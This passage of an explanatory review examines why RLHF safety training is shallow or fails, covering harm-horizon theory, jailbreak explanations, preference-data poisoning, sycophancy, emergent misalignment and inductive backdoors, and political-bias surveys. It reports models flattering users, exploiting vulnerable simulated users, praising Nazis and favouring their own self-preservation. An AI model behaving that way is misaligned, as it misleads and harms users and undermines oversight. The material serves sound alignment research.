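Qi and colleagues' measurements showed that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives this pattern from the training objective. Young assigns each complete answer a harm score from 0 to 1 and assumes that training minimises expected harm plus a KL penalty.

Let *h_t* be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first *t* tokens. Young proves that token *t* contributes the following to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights:

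average over possible openings of Cov(h_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_<t))

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. The second quantity, the score function, is the change in the weights that would make the chosen token *y_t* more likely after the preceding tokens, *y_<t*. A token therefore contributes to training only if the choice of that token affects the expected harm.

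Suppose a model begins its answer by complying 20% of the time and refusing 80% of the time, and expected harm is 0.9 after it complies and 0.1 after it refuses. The covariance for the single number that controls this choice is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.128. If the model later chooses between two words in a compliant answer with the same probabilities, and expected harm is 0.9 whichever word it picks, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.9), or zero.

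Young calls the point at which harm is determined the harm horizon. Training to reduce harm gets no signal from tokens beyond it, so it does not push the model to learn how to recover from a bad start. More data or better optimisation under the same objective would not change this.

In practice, the early part of an answer rarely settles completely whether it is harmful, since the model can always change course. Young also proves a more gradual version, in which a token's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm it explains. Where the horizon falls depends on how the developer scores harm. With a yes-or-no score, an answer may count as harmful from its first compliant sentence. With a scale like XGUARD's, later tokens would still affect the score and receive a signal, because they determine whether the answer becomes vague sympathy or an attack plan.

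Young's remedy is to add a recovery penalty. During training, the model also receives answers that have already gone wrong, and it pays a penalty at each position according to how unlikely it is to turn back. If *p* is the chance that the base model would turn back, and μ is the strength of the penalty at that position, the best chance after training is

σ(log(p/(1 − p)) + μ)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. With *p* at 1% and μ at 5, the chance rises to 60%. With *p* at 0.01%, the same penalty raises it only to about 1.5%, so the method works best where the base model already had some tendency to recover. Young presents this as a theoretical basis for adding such examples to training data, which had already worked in practice, but does not test the new objective on a model. The penalty also moves the model further from its base version, which may cost it some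 fluency or knowledge.

The derivation assumes a fixed prompt, a single answer and a correct harm score. It does not cover persuasion over many turns, where a model might comply in one reply and refuse in the next, which limits what it can explain about McIntosh and colleagues' experiment. Because a network uses the same weights at every position, training on early tokens will also change its predictions for later ones, but Young shows that changes beyond the horizon are unrelated to harm. A tuned model that differs from its base version late in an answer may therefore be no better at recovering.

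Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, like reinforcement learning, can produce shallow training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a different argument for this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, and a model learns little from tokens it already predicts confidently. Their proof assumes that this confidence approaches certainty. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, so the measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption.

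The two derivations suggest that shallow refusals result from how developers usually write the training objective and choose the examples. The cause would then be a gap in the training data, which developers could fill without giving up human feedback by having raters compare different ways to continue an answer that has already gone wrong.

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two informal explanations for why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training did not include.

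Both explanations fit the formula for the ideal tuned model. In the earlier example, the extremist answer scored 6 points below the alternative. With competing objectives, a prompt's wording might make compliance look 4 points more helpful, which would shrink the gap to 2 and raise the probability of the extremist answer from 0.06% to 3.3%. With mismatched generalisation, the reward model might score both answers alike because its training didn't include the wording. The gap would then be zero and the probability would stay at 20%.

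Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 adapted from the developers' safety tests. Removing the feature meant to create a conflict between objectives made the attacks fail, which supports the first explanation. Both models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

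The explanations have held up better. Golchin and Wetter found that models failed far more often when harmful requests were reworded without alarming language, which looks like mismatched generalisation. Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would not solve either problem, because a bigger model still has competing objectives and may understand even more kinds of text that its safety training does not cover. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

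Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among existing abilities and therefore generalises poorly to new attacks. The claim about redistribution agrees with the formula for π*, but poor generalisation does not follow from it. A model can redistribute probability correctly across a very wide range of prompts if it has learned the right distinction from the reward. They also support their claim with studies of reasoning skills, in which the reward came from checkable answers, and apply the conclusion to safety by analogy.

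The paper's own experiment provides little evidence on this question. The attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with a combination. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, none of them extremism. The percentages match one and five out of seven, so they seem to count the categories in which the attack worked. The model's training also went beyond RLHF, so the experiment cannot show that RLHF caused the failures. All three researchers work for a security company, and the paper recommends defences outside the model.

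### A proof that RLHF generalises

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a result in the other direction. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ is a list of numerical features describing a prompt and its answer, and θ lists their weights. The model trains on *n* prompts, and the researchers measure how far its average result on the RLHF objective falls short of the best possible. They prove that, with high probability, this shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would therefore roughly halve the bound.

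The result depends on a condition called feature coverage. Training reveals a feature's effect only if answers to the training prompts differ in that feature. The condition requires the features of every possible prompt and answer to be a combination of the differences seen in training, plus a small remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

A small example shows how coded language could break this condition. Suppose feature 1 records alarming words and feature 2 records dehumanising meaning. The true reward is −6 for the meaning and 0 for the words, but the two always appear together in the training answers, so each answer's features are either (1, 1) or (0, 0). The training data therefore determine that the two weights sum to −6, but not what each weight is. Starting from the untuned model, the training method that Li and colleagues analyse would give each feature a weight of −3.

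A dehumanising answer in coded words has the features (0, 1), so the model deducts 3 points instead of 6. In the earlier example, its probability would be 1.2% instead of 0.06%, about twenty times higher. Adding more training examples of the same kind would not help. The developer would need examples that separate the features, such as a historian quoting slurs to explain them, or a hateful text that contains no slurs. Raters would also have to recognise that the second text was hateful.

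New wording does not necessarily break the coverage condition, because coverage depends on features, not words. If a model represents a coded insult and its plain equivalent in much the same way, training on the plain one also covers the coded one. InstructGPT could follow instructions in French after training almost entirely on English, which shows that this sort of transfer can happen. Results from Golchin and Wetter and from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it often failed for disguised requests, including neo-Nazi ones. These results do not prove that coverage was the missing condition, since the reward could also have been wrong or too complicated to express as a weighted sum.

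Even with good coverage, the guarantee is about average reward over prompts like those in training. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is a coded extremist request and the model loses 6 points of reward on each one, its average falls by only 0.00006 points. Someone trying to extract propaganda would send only such requests. Li and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' because a model can do very well on average and still fail on a particular prompt.

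The proof also assumes that the model receives the true reward for each answer, so it leaves out the errors a reward model makes when it learns from noisy human choices. Li and colleagues checked their predictions in simulations with a few dozen features, not on a language model. They warn that if real preferences do not fit the linear model, people who rely on the guarantees in safety-critical settings could underestimate errors.

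*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from real models about how far the effects of preference training extend. The study applied DPO to three models, including ones that handle images as well as text. The training improved responses to openly malicious requests much more than responses to requests with hidden harmful consequences. The benefit was smaller in more capable models, and in one of them, Qwen3-VL, the training made responses worse. Punctuation made up 56% of the tokens whose probabilities changed most in that model. The training seems to have taught it the form of a safe answer more than the reason for it. However, the study used one preference dataset, and a dataset with more examples of hidden harm might have produced a different result.

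## Experiments on corrupted feedback and later training

Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the model receives the right reward for every answer. Other researchers have deliberately corrupted the rewards, or trained finished models further, and measured how the models' values changed. These experiments alter the ratings or the weights rather than the wording of a request, so they can't show whether a user's prompts can push a model toward extremism. They do bear on whether RLHF is to blame, because they show how poor feedback affects the method's results and how well those results survive later training.

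### Slanted answers that win on quality

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. If a model's slanted answers are also its better-written ones, raters will choose them for their quality, and the reward model may learn to reward the slant too. The model being trained usually writes the answers, so its tendencies determine which features appear together in the data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how strong this effect can become.

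Suppose raters prefer a slanted answer to a neutral one in 80 of 100 comparisons, only because it is better written. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Ideal tuning multiplies the odds of the slanted answer by exp(1.39/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and 16 when β is 0.5. If the model gave the slanted answer 20% of the time before tuning, that share would rise to 50% at β = 1 and 80% at β = 0.5, even though no rater wanted the slant.

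Hahm and colleagues first created a model with this habit by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained a certain common phrase. The good answers kept mentioning "AI", whether or not it was relevant, and the bad ones did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts in place of the raters, and the researchers used the best and worst answers to each prompt as a training pair. Reinforcement learning and DPO each raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without changing the model, raised it from 20% to 60%.

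When two answers differed in little except the word, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings gave the higher score to the answer with the word in 76.9% of such pairs, and answers with the word scored 0.61 points higher on average. With β at 1, a gap of that size would raise the share of answers with the word from 19.4% to only about 31%. Hahm and colleagues set β to 0.001 for reinforcement learning, which barely restrains the model, so the rise to 100% is probably partly due to that setting.

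Twenty crowdworkers who picked the best and worst answers for 1,000 prompts made much the same choices as GPT-4.1. In 36.05% of cases their best answer contained the word and their worst did not, while the reverse happened in 1.31%. Their choices were sensible, because the bad answers told users to do harmful things without any warning. The effect was smaller when the slanted answers were only slightly better, with picking the best of 16 raising their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share of slanted answers did not rise.

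The researchers repeated the test with nine other slants. Three were propaganda for sexism (the claim that one gender is superior), populism and militarism. Three promoted the brands Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and three concerned the model's own goals, such as preserving itself. All nine became more common, but the researchers tested them only by picking the best of several answers, not by reinforcement learning or DPO. The sexist answers come closest to dehumanisation, and none of the slants amounts to endorsing violence.

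The crowdworkers judged only answers slanted towards the word "AI", which gives a rater little reason to object. Raters told to penalise hateful text might well reject well-written propaganda, and it would then no longer win its comparisons. Hahm and colleagues also built the link between slant and quality into their model, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can amplify propaganda under certain conditions, but not that those conditions hold for any model in use.

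Contaminated ratings had some effect on models without the built-in link. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these ratings raised the word's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. In another test, contaminating 5% of the comparisons was enough to make best-of-several selection amplify the slant about as much as the original data did. This matters for developers who use preference data gathered from someone else's model.

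### Attempts to remove the slant

A more accurate reward model does not solve the problem by itself. Hahm and colleagues scored the original model's answers with four outside reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. Picking the highest-scoring answers still made the word more common, because the answers that contained it were better.

They also tried three reward models designed to resist this kind of error. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the word still appeared in 100% of answers, and the tuned model's answers beat the original's more than 90% of the time. With InfoRM, the word appeared in 59% of answers, but the tuned model beat the original only 64% of the time. With RRM, the figures were 67% and 70%. Removing the slant also removed most of the improvement in quality, because the training data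 had so few examples of one without the other. Adding more good answers without the slant would address this directly.

Many developers repeat the cycle, collecting ratings of the tuned model's answers and retraining the reward model on them. In Hahm and colleagues' test, the slant grew as fast as before in the second and third rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then nearly all the newly compared answers contained the word, so the new comparisons no longer favoured it. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

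Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show mathematically how repetition can make matters worse. An answer earns a reward now, but it also becomes training data for the next reward model. A model that took both effects into account would maximise

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

I(x, y) is how the reward model's weights would shift if this answer counted for more in its training data, and g is how a shift in those weights would change the average reward. If the current reward model overrates an answer, honest feedback on it will tend to lower its future score, so the second term counts against the answer.

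Standard RLHF maximises only r, which pushes the model toward overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on such answers can reinforce the reward model's errors, and they found this particularly likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. They report that adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the problem in Llama 3.2 1B. The fault here comes from the usual procedure's omission of that term, which developers could add while still using human ratings.

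### Raters who prefer agreement

If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, training will encourage sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

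Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is in doubt, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

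| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like agreement. Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, and the datasets differ greatly on invalid moral claims, the category closest to extremist views. On those claims, Chatbot Arena's voters often favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that whether feedback rewards or discourages sycophancy can depend on who the raters are and what they think they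 are judging.

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. If a reward model learned from those odds to treat agreeableness as a separate feature, its reward gap would be ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. Ideal tuning would then multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.4 with β at 1, but by about 35 with β at 0.1, the value Hahm and colleagues used for DPO. A reward model that could distinguish valid claims from invalid ones would not apply the same bonus to both.

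Replacing human raters with a model does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, models whose judges were told to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play them down. The effect is modest and comes from a single small model, but it shows that a judge's written instructions can also make a model more sycophantic.

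### When training makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning increases agreement with a false belief. For one prompt, let *p* be the share of the untuned model's answers that agree with the user. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and *m*₀ the same average over the rest. It follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model that the share after tuning is

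p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. The size of the change depends heavily on how likely the untuned model was to agree. If *m*₁ is four times *m*₀, a model that agreed half the time will agree 80% of the time, but a model that agreed once in 1,000 answers will agree only about four times in 1,000.

A few highly rated answers can determine whether tuning makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. Suppose every correction of a false belief scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 6, perhaps because they are unusually charming. Agreeing answers then average only 0.06. If the untuned model agreed half the time, tuning would lower that rate to 42% at β = 2 but raise it to 65% at β = 1, where optimisation is stronger and the highest scores count for more.

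Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters. When optimisation is gentle, the result depends on the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. This average can be negative, and so count against agreement, even if agreeing answers win most comparisons. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because the tenth result is so lopsided. Raters who mildly enjoy agreement but almost always reject excuses for violence could therefore teach a model not to offer them.

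To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models preferred agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Over the full set, a model tuned with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor.

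Preference training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five series, covering every available stage of training. Base models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint sometimes did, including those saved after supervised fine-tuning, so sycophancy seems to begin before preference training. When the user's objection named an alternative, most of the later checkpoints gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

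None of these sycophancy studies shows a model endorsing a user's support for violence or dehumanisation. Shapira and colleagues tested factual errors, and the moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data were not specifically extremist. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which sycophantic AI made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, but a model could have this effect by agreeing with an ordinary political opinion, without writing anything extremist.

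### Further training that changes a model's values

A developer, or anyone who downloads an open model, can train it further on any text. Kai Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned models including GPT-3.5 on politically slanted answers. A few examples were enough to shift the models' stated views, and training on one topic also shifted their views on unrelated topics. This agrees with Paschalides and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning moved political positions much more than prompts did. Both studies examined ordinary left–right political slant.

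Extreme views can also appear when the training examples contain no politics. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some of these answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in some it expressed admiration for leading Nazis.

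In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and training on the same kind of code did not have this effect. The model in the main experiment therefore seems to have learned something beyond the code itself, about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user. This fits, but does not prove, Lu and colleagues' view that later training selects a character from a range the model already has.

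A follow-up by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, showed a more direct link to extremism. Training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were in the 19th century, even in unrelated conversations. In another test, the researchers trained a model on individually harmless personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checks each training example for extremist content could miss such a dataset entirely.

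All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so human comparisons did not cause the new behaviour. The experiments do show that later training may undo a model's earlier preference training. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that very little further training removed the safeguards from 15 models.

### Safety training as a buffer

Earlier safety training can sometimes limit the damage from bad rewards in later training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings with simulated users. Half the users gave sensible feedback, while the other half rewarded answers that pleased them in the short term, even harmful ones. Depending on the setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with ongoing problems such as drug use, gave general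 advice to people considering something harmful, or answered political questions.

The model learned only from the five answers it wrote to each prompt, so training could reinforce only behaviour that it already sometimes showed. Each run produced 3,000 answers, about half of them to the users who rewarded harm. If a model initially wrote harmful answers 20% of the time, about 300 of those 1,500 answers would be harmful. If safety training had cut the rate to 0.06%, the model would write about one on average, leaving very little to reinforce.

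The therapy results support this explanation. Two 7-billion-parameter base models, from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 series, learned to target the vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models with 7 billion parameters did so little or not at all. Because size was the same, Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. However, the chat models had also been through supervised training, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of human preferences.

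Whether a larger model was safer depended on the setting. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers were to users who rewarded harm than to other users. This gap was smaller in larger models in the therapy setting (correlation with size −0.84), but larger in bigger models when they gave general advice (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). Telling the model in the general advice setting that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Larger models seem to have responded more strongly to an explicit reason for caution, but they were also better at detecting from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval.

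The political setting comes closest to testing whether rewards for agreement lead models to endorse users' extreme views. The simulated users included liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right (a far-right movement), and half of them wanted the model to take their side. For that half, how far an answer sided with the user explained 65% of the variation in reward. Many answers presented the opposing view first and then argued that the user was right, so they looked more balanced than they were. But the main results combine all four ideologies, and the score measured agreement, not support for violence or dehumanisation.

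The buffer may also depend on the training method. If safety training has made a behaviour rare, a model that learns only from its own answers will rarely encounter it, whereas supervised fine-tuning can supply it directly. This may help explain why the fine-tuning experiments changed models' values so easily. Eshuijs and colleagues could not use models' answers before training to predict which would become harmful. Several Qwen models started with no difference in harm between the two groups of users, yet ended far apart. Of the safety benchmarks the researchers compared, only one for sycophancy was a strong predictor, and only in the general advice setting.

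## Surveys of whose values the training encodes

McIntosh and colleagues also claimed that RLHF represents the values of the groups that control the models, not those of a diverse public. This could be true even of a model that semantic manipulation cannot sway. The claim matters for extremism because someone has to decide where dissent ends and extremism begins. Some raters would call a defence of an armed uprising legitimate politics and others would call it extremism, and a model trained on ratings learns the boundary from its raters.

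### How one reward model hides disagreement

Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score, no matter how divided the raters were. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, ideal tuning with β at 1 makes it give A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the raters preferred B.

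Pooling can also weaken protection against extremist content that only a few raters recognise. Suppose 5% of raters spot a coded slur in answer B and always reject it, while the rest see no difference and choose at random. Answer A then wins only 52.5% of comparisons. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before tuning would still write the slur 47.5% of the time with β at 1, and 27% with β at 0.1.

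Pooling does much less harm where nearly everyone agrees. If 99% of raters prefer an answer that condemns a massacre to one that praises it, the gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. The same model would praise the massacre 1% of the time when β is 1 and practically never when β is 0.1.

In practice, reward models' scores contradict many individual raters' choices. Revel and colleagues studied a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and found that it scored the rater's rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. They attribute this partly to ambiguous examples. Some of the contradicted choices were probably mistakes and others may have been deliberate minority judgements, but the data do not separate the two.

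### Opinion polls as a yardstick

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The score for a question is

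alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale of options to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model put all its probability on the second, W would be 1 and the score 0.67. If the model chose the fourth option, the score would be 0.

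The table gives the average scores for two pairs of models, with the base model listed first in each pair. Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may also have had some tuning.

| Group | OpenAI davinci | OpenAI text-davinci-003 | AI21 j1-grande | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
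| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's base model came closest to moderates, while text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, came closest to liberals. It was also closer than the base model to people with higher incomes and more education. AI21's tuned model changed much less and stayed closest to moderates, so human feedback does not have a fixed political effect.

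The tuned OpenAI model matched every group in the table, including liberals, less well than the base model did. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas members of any real group disagree with each other. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature of liberal opinion. Ideal tuning with a small β would sharpen the model's answers in this way, but OpenAI has not published enough about the model's training to confirm the cause.

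The raters may explain some of the shift. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were mostly young and college-educated. Almost none were over 65, and the models reflected that age group's views poorly. But the base models reflected older people's views poorly too, and Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have used different workers for its commercial models.

Using test questions written by language models, Perez and colleagues (2022) had already reported that models expressed stronger political views after RLHF. Santurkar and colleagues cite their results on gun rights as an example of views associated with the political left. Finding that a model's views became stronger is different from finding that they moved left. Under the formula for ideal tuning, training can strengthen a preference, but the direction has to come from the rewards or the starting model.

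*ZYN* (2023) trained a small model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, with reinforcement learning on questions about gun ownership, while another model judged whether each answer opposed guns. The original model had no clear position. Rewarding opposition raised the estimated probability of an anti-gun answer to 0.72, and rewarding support lowered it to 0.14. Although a model rather than a group of people judged the answers, the same algorithm produced opposite positions on guns when the reward changed.

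### The dispute over forced choices

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which few people put to a chatbot. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that used the test, ten of which had pressed models to pick one of the four permitted answers.

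Without that pressure, most of the ten models tested usually declined to pick an answer. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave an invalid one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63% of them and refused to answer at all in only 6%.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than asking how it "perceives" a proposition, shifted its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text, such as a blog post, while still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 23. On economic questions, about two-thirds of the changes went from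 left to right.

All of those reversals went from agreement to disagreement. The models may therefore have had a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements, which the questionnaire recorded as ideology. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, so the test seems to identify a model's general leaning better than its exact position. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting of the test.

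*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass as a consistent basis for comparing many models, and cites a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. It concedes that fixed options miss much of what a model would write freely. The agreement between questionnaires suggests that the lean doesn't depend on the choice of questions, but it doesn't resolve the problem with fixed options if the other questionnaires also use them.

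Evidence from ordinary answers suggests some political lean is real. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. The study measured readers' perceptions, which depend partly on their own politics. Its findings are compatible with the even-handed text Tam found in a tuned Llama model, because models and prompts differ.

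The results of such surveys also go out of date quickly. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 American campaign. The traits that the models associated with the candidates shifted over the course of more than 16 million answers.

### Bias that the model does not state

A model can avoid a prejudiced statement and still treat groups differently. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested for this by giving Llama 3 8B matched texts in African American English and Standard American English and measuring which personality traits it associated with the writer. The score for a trait is

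q = average of log(p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | Standard American English))

A positive score means the model links the trait more with African American English. The texts do not mention race, so the researchers call this covert bias. They measured overt bias by naming the racial group instead.

The researchers tuned the model with DPO, ORPO, and RLOO, which uses reinforcement learning against a reward model. None of these methods changed the covert pattern much. Before and after tuning, the model linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. In a separate test with texts that did not match in meaning, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs with African American English. Overt bias was easier to change, but those measurements are noisy because the researchers had few racial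 terms to test with.

Supervised training before DPO made the associations harder to shift. DPO alone raised the average trait score on matched texts by 0.175, so the ratio of probabilities rose by about 19%. When DPO followed supervised training, the score rose by 0.053 and the ratio by about 5%. These averages include compliments as well as insults, so a rise does not by itself mean more prejudice.

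Barnhart and colleagues conclude that current methods are inadequate for this kind of bias. An earlier abstract of *Aligning to What?* reported that in most cases tuning worsened both kinds of bias or left them relatively unchanged, but the full paper describes the changes as marginal. The team trained mainly on HH-RLHF and accept that there was no reason to expect it to remove covert bias completely. They also trained only a small set of added weights. Meta's own tuned version, Llama 3 Instruct, had received far more training and showed a flatter pattern, but it linked most traits, good and bad, with Standard American English.

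The experiment is therefore better evidence of a gap in the ratings than of a limit on RLHF. Raters can't penalise a prejudice that never appears in the answers they compare. A model trained on such ratings might refuse to insult a group by name but still help to present its members as inferior in less direct ways, although Barnhart and colleagues did not test this.

### The developers' own tests

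OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias that use open-ended requests. Each company designed and ran its own test and used its own model as the main grader, so the results are self-reported. Both companies also have a commercial interest in appearing neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI".

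OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
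- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, among which o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107) had the worst scores. Bias was greatest on charged questions, particularly liberal ones. One of the three most common faults was amplifying the user's slant, which is the fault closest to radicalisation.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1 answer in 100 were political, nearly 1% of political answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01%.

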